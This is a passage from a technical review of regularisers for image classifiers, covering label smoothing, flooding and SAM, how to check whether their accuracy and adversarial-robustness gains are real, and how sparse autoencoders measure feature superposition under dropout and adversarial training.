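A smoothing strength of 0.1 is a sensible starting point. Pereyra and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.5 or higher and found 0.1 best for images, text and translation, and 0.2 best for recognising speech sounds. If a network fits its training data easily, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 are also worth trying. Accuracy often depends little on the exact value. In *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, test error changed little for strengths between 0.02 and 0.8 and rose quickly as the strength approached 1.

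If the probabilities matter as well as the answers, the target for the right class should not be much lower than the expected accuracy. By this rule, a ten-class network that is right 95% of the time needs an α of about 0.05 or less, or temperature scaling afterwards. Even 0.05 can be too much, as it was for ResNeXt-29 on CIFAR-10, so α has to be chosen using the ECE on validation data.

The hard-label loss shows whether label smoothing is having an effect. With ten classes and α = 0.1, this loss should level off near 0.09. If it is much higher, the network has not fitted its training data well enough to become overconfident, and label smoothing would probably help little.

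Ordinary targets are safer than smoothed ones when the network will serve as a teacher for distillation, when other tasks will reuse its frozen features, or when developers will use its confidence to choose which cases a person reviews. A developer who needs smoothing for accuracy can compare it with MaxSup for distillation and feature reuse, although Zhou, Li and colleagues did not test MaxSup for distillation.

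Uniform smoothing is also a poor choice when several people have labelled each example and disagree, because their votes already form a soft target that shows which classes are easy to confuse. Kudo used a version of CIFAR-10 with many labels per image and found that training on the votes gave representations that kept more information about the label than uniform smoothing did, for the same amount of information about the image. Published findings conflict on whether label smoothing makes models more resistant to attack, so robustness is no reason to choose it without testing.

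## Checking that the gains in accuracy and robustness are real

The findings on label smoothing and robustness conflict mainly because some of the attacks were too weak. Many of the accuracy gains are only a few tenths of a point, a difference that can easily arise by chance.

### A fair baseline

The baseline should get as many tuning runs as the new method, including runs that vary shared settings such as the learning rate and weight decay. Suppose ten settings of a regulariser all have the same true accuracy, and measured accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best of the ten will score about 0.46 points too high on average. If someone tries ten settings of the new method but only one of the baseline, and compares the best scores on the test images, the new method will usually look better even when the two are equally accurate.

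Choosing a regulariser's setting by its test results tends to overstate the gain. Choosing it on a separate validation set removes most of this bias. Retraining with the chosen setting and new random seeds, and reporting only those runs, removes the rest.

Computation should match too. For SAM, this means giving ordinary training twice as many epochs and stretching its learning-rate schedule to fit.

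An experiment should also report the hard-label loss of every network, including the baseline. If a flooded network with b = 0.05 ends at a hard-label loss of 0.01, flooding did not hold the loss at the intended level. This can happen with data augmentation, because the program compares b with the loss on cropped and flipped images, which are harder to fit than the originals. A useful control is an ordinary network stopped early at the same hard-label loss as the regularised one. If the control does equally well on test data, the regulariser has no advantage over stopping early.

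### How much a score varies by chance

A test set is a sample of all the inputs the network could meet. If the network is right on a share p of them, its accuracy on n random test images has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

An accuracy of 64% measured on 10,000 test images has a standard error of 0.48 percentage points. In the original flooding experiments, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 63.38% to 63.70%, a gain of 0.32 points, or 32 images. If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 0.48 × √2 = 0.68 points, about twice the gain, so one run of each method does not establish an improvement. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 88.05% to 89.61%. That gain of 1.56 points is about 3.5 times its standard error of 0.45, calculated the same way, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain it.

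A paired test is more sensitive because both networks classify the same images. McNemar's test uses only the images that exactly one network gets right, and compares how many of these each network gets right. Suppose there are 200 such images in CIFAR-100. A gain of 32 images then means a split of 116 to 84. If the networks were equally good, each count would vary around 100 with a standard deviation of about 7, so 116 would be fairly strong evidence of a difference. With 2,000 such images, the same gain would mean a split of 1,016 to 984, which is well within chance. The test requires each network's answer for every image, which can't be recovered from published accuracies.

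Even a paired test compares only two particular networks. Training again with a different seed changes the initial weights and the order of the examples, which changes the accuracy. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, five runs per method give a standard error of 0.19 points for the difference between the two averages. More runs do not remove the error that comes from the choice of test images, because all the runs use the same ones.

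A gain can also be real in one setup and absent in another. Bae and colleagues re-tested flooding and got less favourable results, so a user with another network cannot count on its 1.56-point gain.

### What a failed attack proves

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the radius, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Accuracy under any one attack is therefore only an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy, as Summers and Dinneen (2019) point out in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*.

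AutoAttack, the usual starting point, comes from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines four attacks:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size to raise the cross-entropy
- APGD-DLR, which does the same with a loss based on ratios of logit differences, so that rescaling the logits has no effect
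- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction
- Square Attack, which tries random changes to square patches and uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Two attacks that each reduce accuracy to 60% could together reduce it to as low as 20% if they succeed on different images. Croce and Hein found networks on which some of the attacks failed badly but at least one worked well.

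AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so nobody can make a defence look better by tuning the attack poorly. But they also aren't adapted to how a particular defence works, which is why MeanSparse scored lower under an adaptive attack.

### How an attack can go wrong

Very confident predictions can leave an attack without a usable gradient. With two classes and a logit gap of 20, the wrong class has a probability of about two in a billion. In 32-bit arithmetic, the right class's probability rounds to exactly 1 and the loss to 0, so the rounding error can be larger than the gradient. Dividing all the logits by 10 before the attack, or attacking the logit difference directly, solves this without changing any predicted class.

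Label smoothing produces the opposite condition, small logit gaps. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, give a formula that shows why a small gap is no protection by itself. If the logits change linearly with the input, the smallest change per input value that turns class y into class j is

(z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁.

The radius is the logit gap divided by the sum of the absolute differences between the two logits' input gradients. With a gap of 8 and a sum of 400, the radius is 0.02, or about 5/255. Dividing every logit by 10 also divides the gradients by 10, so the radius is 0.8/40, which is still 0.02. The network becomes more robust only if the gradients shrink by a larger factor than the gap. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training had this effect on handwritten digits, while label smoothing alone shrank both and made the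 network slightly less robust.

An attack on a network with small gaps can still get stuck. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a one-dimensional sketch. In a similar case, suppose one input value can move by up to 1 in either direction, and the right class's logit starts 0.7 ahead. When the value moves down, the lead shrinks to 0.4 and then grows again. When it moves up, the lead grows slightly, then falls below zero at a distance of 0.8. An attack that follows the slope moves down and stops where the lead is 0.4, missing the adversarial example in the other direction. It would find that example from a different starting point.

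Several results point to gradient masking:

- a one-step attack does more damage than an attack with many steps
- a gradient-free attack, or adversarial examples made on another network, do more damage than a direct gradient attack
- accuracy keeps falling as the attack gets more steps or more starting points
- accuracy stays above zero even when the attack has no limit on the size of the change.

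A network can pass one of these checks and fail another, so an evaluation should include them all.

### Label smoothing from 75% down to 0.15%

In 2019, several groups reported that label smoothing made networks robust without adversarial training. Summers and Dinneen trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it at a maximum-norm radius of 0.03, slightly under 8/255. Under a 10-step attack it kept 41.7% accuracy, nearly as much as an adversarially trained network. Other tests in the same paper overturn this result. The last column shows accuracy under SPSA, a gradient-free attack, which they ran on 1,000 of the test images. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

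| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Label smoothing | 86.9 | 41.7 | 34.4 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| Adversarial | 75.8 | 46.1 | 45.3 | 45.2 | 45.4 |

The adversarially trained network's accuracy hardly changes after 10 attack steps, while the smoothed network loses most of its apparent robustness. With label smoothing, accuracy after 10 steps was only 0.9% on CIFAR-100 and 4.4% on house numbers. Summers and Dinneen conclude that label smoothing mostly makes adversarial examples harder to find.

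In *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, Goibert and Dohmatob (2019) also reported gains in robustness to FGSM and three other attacks. All four rely on gradients, so these results cannot rule out gradient masking.

Shafahi and colleagues added random noise to the training images. Without the noise, label smoothing left 0% accuracy on handwritten digits under a 40-step attack. With the noise, one label-smoothed CIFAR-10 network kept 53.9% accuracy under a 20-step attack at 8/255, but only 40.7% when the attack used logit differences instead of cross-entropy. They looked more closely at a related network trained with noise and a penalty on large logits. It passed the check with unlimited perturbations, and plots of its loss in random directions looked smooth. But its accuracy fell from 52.3% after 20 attack steps to 40.9% after 1,000, which put it below adversarial training.

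In 2020, Fu and colleagues tested much stronger smoothing, α = 0.9, on a large network. With ten classes, the ideal logit gap is then only 0.75. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, and all attacks have a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74 | 86.83 |
| FGSM, one step | 67.17 | 56.88 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83 | 51.24 |
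| MultiTargeted | 25.02 | 50.34 |
| APGD-CE | 6.86 | 49.35 |
| ODI | 0.15 | 49.13 |
| PGD examples made on an ordinary network | 8.15 | 85.15 |

MultiTargeted aims at different wrong classes over 18 restarts. ODI restarts 20 times from points chosen to give varied logits, and left about 15 of the 10,000 test images correctly classified. The paper labels the APGD-CE column as AutoAttack, but APGD-CE is only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, so running all four could only have lowered the figure.

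The starting point also made a large difference to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which limits the Euclidean length of the change. The smoothed network had 37.8% accuracy when the attack started from the original image, but 8.5% when it started from a black image. For the adversarially trained network, the two figures differed by only one percentage point. Fu and colleagues conclude that label smoothing gives no real or stable robustness, though they did not find out why it misleads attacks so effectively.

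The two papers report conflicting results for adversarial examples made on another network. Summers and Dinneen found that a smoothed network kept 66.7% accuracy against examples made on an ordinary one, compared with 8.15% in the later test. Their examples were fairly weak, since a second ordinary network still had 26.8% accuracy against them, and the two groups also used different networks. A defence has to withstand the stronger attack, so the lower figure matters more.

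Fu and colleagues still suggest label smoothing where a low level of defence is enough and little computation is available. That suggestion is hard to accept, because an attacker could train an ordinary network, make adversarial examples on it and use them to defeat the smoothed network without access to its weights. In more recent work by Mouton and colleagues, standard medical-image networks trained with label smoothing had almost no robust accuracy.

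### SAM at a very small radius

The evidence for SAM holds up better, but only for tiny perturbations. Zhang and colleagues ran AutoAttack at a Euclidean radius of 32/255 on the small ResNets they trained with different values of ρ, and on adversarially trained ones. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
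|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.5 | 31.7 | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 95.5 | 48.1 | 78.8 | 20.2 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 51.8 | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean radius 128/255 | 89.2 | 84.8 | 64.2 | 57.5 |

A gain of 20 points on CIFAR-10 is far larger than sampling error, and it doesn't look like a result of gradient masking either. Switching from 10-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 6.8 points for SAM at ρ = 0.4 and by 9.8 points for SGD, so the stronger attack did not expose a weakness specific to SAM.

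But the radius is very small. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, and spreading a change of Euclidean length 32/255 evenly over them alters each by about 0.6 on the 0–255 scale. If colour values must be whole numbers, the attacker could change a third of them by one step each. The standard Euclidean radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, about four times as large. A maximum-norm radius of 8/255 allows changes with a Euclidean length up to 14 times 32/255.

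The paper's main tables have no results for SAM at either standard radius. Robust accuracy can only fall as the radius grows, so 51.8% is an upper limit for that network at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. The true figure is probably far lower, because about half of the test images already have an adversarial example within a quarter of that distance.

Adversarial training with a small radius is a more informative comparison. On CIFAR-100, training at a Euclidean radius of 16/255 gave 74.3% clean accuracy and 57.9% under the same attack. Its clean accuracy was 4.4 points lower than that of SAM with ρ = 0.4, but its robust accuracy was more than twice as high. Someone who needs resistance to small perturbations would usually do better with adversarial training, provided they have about five times as much computation for training as SAM needs. SAM makes sense when clean accuracy is the priority and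 added robustness is useful but not essential.

The size of SAM's robustness gain depends on the architecture and the baseline. In a comparison of architectures, SAM raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.9 points on a small ResNet, but by only 2.4 on a wider one and 2.9 on a vision transformer. The paper's opening table shows a larger improvement on CIFAR-100, from 3.4% to 25.4%, because its baseline is the optimiser Adam. With SGD as the baseline, the improvement is from 11.4% to 25.4%.

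Two of the paper's other results are best set aside. Its tables give both 47.8% and 57.8% for SAM on CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.3, and its accuracies on images with noise, blur and similar corruptions are implausibly low for every method.

### Do flat minima imply robustness?

If SAM finds flatter minima and also improves robustness, flatness might be the cause. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, argue that it helps only locally, close to the inputs where someone has measured it. They use a quantity called relative sharpness, which is small when the loss is flat. For the output layer and a single example, it equals

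‖w‖² · ‖h‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where w stands for the output weights, h for the last hidden layer's activations and pⱼ for the predicted probability of class j. The last factor is close to zero whenever the network is confident.

This formula does not use the correct label, so it treats a confident mistake as just as flat as a confident correct answer. Walter and colleagues found that attacks tend to move images out of sharper regions into large, flat ones where the network is confidently wrong. They call such a region the "Uncanny Valley".

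Higher confidence can lower relative sharpness without improving robustness. Take two classes with a logit difference of 4, so that the probabilities are 0.982 and 0.018 and the last factor in relative sharpness is 0.035. Doubling the output weights raises the difference to 8 and multiplies ‖w‖² by four, but the last factor falls to 0.00067. Relative sharpness therefore drops to about a thirteenth of its previous value, although exactly the same perturbations change the prediction.

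Walter and colleagues also derived a radius within which a flat loss should stay nearly constant. In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) found an error in this derivation. The bound leaves out the gradients of individual examples, which need not be zero at a minimum of the training loss, even though their average is.

The counterexample has three training examples, all with the input 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best possible model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. For an example with label 1, moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss by 0.0023, but the bound on this increase is only 0.000011, less than 1/210 of the actual increase.

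Opazo then tested five networks trained on CIFAR-10 by changing their last hidden activations in the direction that raises the loss fastest. When the change was 0.1% of the activations' length, the omitted gradient term was typically about ten times the curvature term. A corrected bound on the increase in loss includes both:

‖d‖ · ‖g‖ + (D²/8) · ‖d‖².

Here d is the change to the activations, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to them, and D is the largest distance between the output weights of any two classes. Low curvature helps little if the gradient is large. A guarantee for images would also require a limit on how far a small change to the image can move the activations.

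The counterexample disproves the claimed radius but not the observation that adversarial examples often lie in flat regions. Opazo's preprint also shows that this formula shares a weakness with ordinary sharpness. Adding the same vector to every class's output weights can make the formula's value arbitrarily large without changing any prediction.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured flatness by how little the *adversarial* loss changes when the weights move. Across many adversarially trained networks, they found a correlation of 0.85 between this flatness and robustness. Early stopping improved both, but some smoother activation functions made the loss flatter without clearly improving robustness. SAM instead flattens the loss on unaltered inputs, so the correlation does not show that a network trained with SAM will resist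 attack.

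## Measuring which features the model has learned

Measuring how a regulariser changes a network's features is difficult because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers have measured these effects for dropout and adversarial training, mostly in small networks, and their results on adversarial training seem to contradict each other.

### Five features in two neurons

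Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input x is a list of features, each of which is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes this list through a hidden layer h with fewer neurons than there are features, then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

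Column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and b is a learned offset for each output. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on more important features.

With two neurons and five features that were always active, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four features, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The last two arrangements are examples of superposition.

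The price is interference: an active feature also changes the readings of other features unless their directions are at right angles to its own. Suppose the five pentagon directions have length 1. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the five readings in Wᵀh are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU removes the negative readings, and an offset of −0.31 removes the two small positive ones. (The offset also lowers feature 1's own reading to 0.69, but slightly longer directions can make up for that.)

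If both neighbours of feature 1 are active and feature 1 is not, feature 1's reading is 0.62, which is too large for the offset to cancel. When each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, a given pair is active together only 1% of the time, so these errors add little to the average loss.

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction loss that support part of these findings. The bounds are tight when features are very rarely active. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of the toy model carries over to real networks.

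### How overlap can help an attacker

When feature directions overlap, an attacker can shift the reading of one feature by changing the inputs for the others. If all directions were at right angles, an input change of Euclidean length 0.1 could shift the reading of feature 1 by at most 0.1. In the pentagon, an attacker can spread a change of the same length over all five inputs, in proportion to the readings above, and shift feature 1 by 0.158. This makes the squared error 2.5 times as large, which equals the number of features per neuron. In larger toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per neuron.

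Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea in classifiers. A classifier's output weights contain one direction per class, so the overlaps between classes are easy to calculate. In a synthetic task with as many hidden dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations PGD found closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that vulnerability can also have other causes.

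Stevinson and colleagues found similar patterns in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. An attack that changed the model's prediction from truck to car also lowered the logit for horses and raised the one for ships, as expected from the overlaps between the class directions. Weight decay made such side effects more predictable. As they raised it from 0.1 to 2.0, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79, and the number of directions that captured 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6.

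Weight decay can therefore change how a network arranges its features. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that this may inadvertently make the network vulnerable, but these figures describe the form of successful attacks and don't measure how many succeed.

### Extracting features with a sparse autoencoder

In a real network, nobody knows the hidden features in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover them from a layer's activations. It turns an activation vector x with N entries into a longer code z with D entries, most of which are zero, and rebuilds x from D learned directions dᵢ:

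z = ReLU(Ex + b), x′ = Σ zᵢdᵢ.

The matrix E and the offset b are learned too. Training minimises

‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|.

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises every active entry. Suppose the autoencoder has learned the five pentagon directions and receives an activation of length 1 along direction 1. It can rebuild this activation exactly from direction 1 with a strength of 1, or from the two neighbouring directions with a strength of 1.62 each. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.10 for the first code and 0.32 for the second, so training favours the code with a single feature.

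Image networks produce an activation vector at every position in the image. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains sparse autoencoders on vectors from randomly chosen patches at one layer of a vision transformer. Bereska and colleagues likewise treat each position in a convolutional network as a separate sample. With this approach, an edge detector that fires all over an image counts as one feature.

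An autoencoder can divide the features wrongly. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) describes feature absorption, where a specific feature also represents a more general one that often occurs with it. For instance, when the picture shows a cat, the "cat" entry might also represent "animal", in place of the "animal" entry. The reconstruction can still be excellent, so a low error does not prove that the autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

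### The number of effective features

Counting every entry that ever fires would give a rare, faint feature the same importance as one the network uses constantly. Bereska and colleagues instead start from each feature's usage share pᵢ, which is its total activation over all inputs divided by the total activation of all features. The entropy of these shares is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and the number of effective features is

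F = exp(H).

Dividing F by the number of neurons N gives their measure of superposition.

If four features have usage shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.25 + 3 × 0.23 = 0.94, so F is about 2.56. In a layer with two neurons, that is 1.28 effective features per neuron. The table compares this layer with others of the same size.

| Usage shares | F | F/N with two neurons |
|---|---|---|
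| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4.16 | 2.08 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.48 | 0.74 |

F rises when a network spreads its activity more evenly, even if the network gains no features. For example, F rises from 2.56 to 3.00 when a layer drops one of its four features and uses the other three equally.

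F also depends on the autoencoder. If the autoencoder splits the feature whose share is 0.7 into two features with shares of 0.35 each, F rises from 2.56 to 4.16 even though the network has not changed.

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, and a ratio F/N above 1 as superposition. This is not literally true in the last row, where F/N is only 0.74 but the features still interfere, because three directions in a two-neuron layer cannot all be at right angles. The ratio works better for comparing networks than for deciding whether a single network has superposition.

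The measure was validated on 100 toy models with 20 features and five neurons each. Superposition calculated from the known weights had a correlation of 0.94 with superposition estimated from the autoencoder's output alone. This shows that the autoencoder ranks toy models almost correctly, but it doesn't show that its absolute counts are right.

The count also has to be stable as the autoencoder grows. In a network with 64 hidden neurons and λ of at least 0.1, F levelled off as the dictionary size D increased. With λ = 0.01, F kept growing because the autoencoder split features more and more finely. Setting λ = 10 suppressed features altogether.

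Bereska and colleagues ran a further check on small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. Reversing needed about 12 effective features and sorting about 10, and performance collapsed when the networks were compressed much below that many dimensions. The networks did not use superposition, probably because the tasks use most of their features on every input, so interference between features would hurt performance.

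### Dropout lowers the count

Bereska and colleagues tested dropout on a task with three groups of four bits. Part of the input specifies one group, and the network has to output whether that group contains an odd number of ones. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 16 to 128 neurons at dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. The number of effective features fell steadily as the dropout rate rose, by up to 50%.

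They suggest that dropout makes the network store each feature in several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features. At a dropout rate of 0.5, a feature stored in one neuron disappears half the time, while a feature copied across three neurons disappears completely only one time in eight. But if each feature takes three neurons and none are shared, 64 neurons can hold only 21 features. Consistent with this, narrow networks lost features sharply while wide ones were less affected. They did not observe the copies directly, and neither did Liu, Bauer and Manning, who suspected similar copies of facts in language models.

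Accuracy fell along with the feature count, so the network may have failed to learn some of the lost features. The experiment would be more convincing if it compared networks with and without dropout at the same accuracy.

### Adversarial training can raise or lower it

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction on two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and on CIFAR-10. They varied the number of classes and the width of the networks, and used autoencoders with four entries per neuron and λ = 0.1 throughout. Adversarial training reduced superposition in some cases and increased it in others.

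| Setting | Change in effective features under adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Two classes | rose, at most to double |
| Three classes | rose under moderate attacks, fell under stronger ones |
| Ten classes | fell by up to 60%, most in early layers |
| One hidden layer, 8 neurons | fell, whatever the number of classes |
| One hidden layer, 512 neurons | rose, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | fell by up to 50% |
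| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, deep layers | rose up to fourfold |

Bereska and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much spare capacity a network has. A wide network with an easy task can add features that help it resist attacks, while a narrow network with a hard task must drop some features. When they cut the ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width, the increase in the deep layers disappeared.

These results are exploratory, and most of the figures in the table are the largest changes observed, not averages. The small-image experiments used three runs per setting, and the ResNet-18 trend with width is based on four widths. Some two-class networks had fewer features than three-class ones, which the explanation does not predict.

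The counts may also depend on the choice of inputs. Bereska and colleagues estimated the trends by combining counts from clean and attacked images, but an attack can itself activate more features, so a higher count on attacked images can reflect the attack as well as the training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis reported that PGD raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage of a ResNet-18 from 126 to 351.

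### Toy models that only lose features

Elhage and colleagues briefly tried adversarial training on their toy model and found that it reduced superposition. To remove it completely, they needed perturbations 80% as long as the inputs.

Gorton and Lewis studied this more systematically, with 100 features and 20 hidden neurons. They trained on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, with perturbations 10% as long as the input. At a given level of sparsity, adversarial training lowered the number of features per neuron. In a pair of networks they examined closely, the adversarially trained one had about half as much interference between features on average.

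The next experiments used ImageNet and ResNet-18 networks trained against attacks of different sizes. The true features of such a network cannot be observed directly, so the autoencoder's reconstruction error served as a proxy for superposition. For the same limit on active entries, more robust networks had consistently lower error.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports the same direction of effect in a transformer. With matched autoencoders, the error was 1.129 for the robust network and 1.160 for the standard one, a reduction of 2.65%. Three autoencoders per network gave nearly identical values. With normalised activations, measured using one autoencoder per network, the reduction was about 12%, so its size depends heavily on how the activations are scaled.

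Reconstruction error can fall without any reduction in superposition. Suppose a network packs a hundred features into a single plane within a layer of 512 neurons. This is extreme superposition, yet an autoencoder with four entries (left, right, up and down in that plane) can rebuild every activation exactly with at most two active. Adversarial training might lower the error by confining the activations to fewer directions, regardless of how the number of features changes.

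Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, asked which features adversarial training removes. The toy model again had 100 features and 20 neurons, but Elimadi designated 30 as robust and 70 as non-robust before training. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity tested. At the two highest levels, 88% and 90%, the standard model dropped none.

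This match follows largely from how Elimadi built the data. The robust features were multiplied by 6 and the non-robust ones by 0.2, so the non-robust features had one-thirtieth of the amplitude. At 90% sparsity, the average input has a length of about 9.4, which allows a perturbation of about 0.9. An active non-robust feature has a value of about 0.19, and the seven that are typically active have a combined length of about 0.5, so one perturbation can cancel them all. Protecting them also does little to reduce the loss, because failing to reconstruct a robust feature adds 900 times as much squared error as failing to reconstruct a non-robust one.

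Ilyas and colleagues define non-robust features in terms of labels. Elimadi's non-robust features do not fit that definition because the task is reconstruction, which has no classes to predict. Elimadi's features are only small numbers that the model has to copy, and the paper describes them as an approximation.

Two further choices limit the conclusions that can be drawn from this result. Elimadi chose the range of sparsity because adversarial training consistently removed more features there, and reports that the difference disappears at much lower and much higher values. The threshold for calling a feature "represented" is also very low, at a direction length of 0.01. Reconstruction multiplies a feature by the square of this length, so a feature at the threshold would have 0.01% of its original strength after reconstruction.

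Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had more harmful interference than the ones the model kept. The formula in the paper does not support this. As written, it uses WWᵀ, which has one row for each of the 20 hidden dimensions, so it cannot assign an interference value to each of the 100 features. Measuring interference between features requires WᵀW, the matrix that Elhage and colleagues used, which has one row per feature.

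### How the results can fit together

The toy models' data contain exactly 100 features. In Elimadi's experiment at 90% sparsity, the standard model already represented all of them, so adversarial training could only keep the number the same or lower it. An image classifier is not limited to a fixed set of features and can learn a new combination of pixels if that helps it resist attacks.

The toy models' capacity also supports this conclusion. They have 20 neurons for 100 features, so they resemble the narrow networks in which Bereska and colleagues also found a decrease.

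The studies also use different measures. The measure for the toy models is the sum of the squared lengths of feature directions, the ImageNet experiment uses reconstruction error, and F depends on how evenly a network uses its features. If adversarial training removed one dominant non-robust feature and spread the activity over the rest, the number of represented features would fall while F rose.

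The results for ResNet-18 are the hardest to reconcile. Gorton and Lewis interpret their ImageNet results as evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition, whereas Bereska and colleagues found up to four times as many effective features in deep layers on CIFAR-10. The studies used different datasets, autoencoders and measures, so we cannot tell from them which difference explains the conflicting results.

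Researchers could settle much of this by training standard and adversarially trained versions of the same ResNet-18 at several widths, then fitting one autoencoder jointly to the activations of each pair. Bereska and colleagues propose such a shared dictionary because it would show which features adversarial training removes, keeps and adds. Computing F and the reconstruction error on the same networks would also show whether the measures disagree.

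The next step would be to test each feature's robustness by measuring how well it predicts the label on clean and attacked images. If adversarial training mainly removes features that lose their predictive value under attack, Elimadi's explanation holds beyond the toy model. If wide networks also gain features that keep their predictive value, the capacity explanation of Bereska and colleagues is right too, and a higher feature count is compatible with better robustness.

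A test that takes less compute would be to add class labels to Elimadi's model, vary the amplitude ratio from 1 to 30 and widen the hidden layer from 20 to 200 neurons. If the model stops dropping the non-robust features when the ratio is close to 1, it was dropping them because of their low amplitude.

### A protocol for comparing regularisers

A difference in F means something only if the regulariser is the main thing that differs between the networks. A fair comparison would:

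1. train the same architecture on the same data with each method, at least three and preferably five times with different random seeds
2. choose regularisation strengths that give nearly the same clean accuracy, or plot F against accuracy over a range of strengths
3. record activations from the same layers on the same clean test images, with dropout switched off
4. rescale each network's activations to the same overall size
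5. train several autoencoders per network, with the same dictionary size, penalty and number of updates
6. report F, F/N, the reconstruction error and the number of entries that never fire.

Rescaling matters because several regularisers make activations smaller. With a fixed λ, halving all the activations has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length 1, are active equally often, and have values of 0.2 and 1. With λ = 0.1, the best code gives them strengths of 0.15 and 0.95, so F is 1.49. If the network shrinks both values to a fifth, the best strengths are 0 and 0.15, so the autoencoder misses the first feature and F drops to 1, even though the network still has both features.

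Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations to keep changes in scale from affecting their measurements. Bereska and colleagues do not mention doing this, so changes in scale may have contributed to their results. Dividing all of a layer's activations by one number is safer than scaling each neuron separately, which changes the angles between features.

In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, the three autoencoders give very similar results, but they were all applied to the same robust and standard networks. Only retraining the networks could show whether two standard networks would also differ by 2.65%.

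The comparison should then be repeated with a larger dictionary and a different λ. Absolute counts will change, but a real difference between regularisers should keep its direction. If one network's activations are much harder to reconstruct at the same penalty, the autoencoder may be missing some of that network's features, so comparing the networks at equal reconstruction error is a useful second check.

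### Label smoothing, SAM and flooding

No one appears to have published effective-feature counts for networks trained with label smoothing or SAM, and the main flooding studies did not measure hidden features. The contrast between label smoothing and the other regularisers is therefore untested on this measure.

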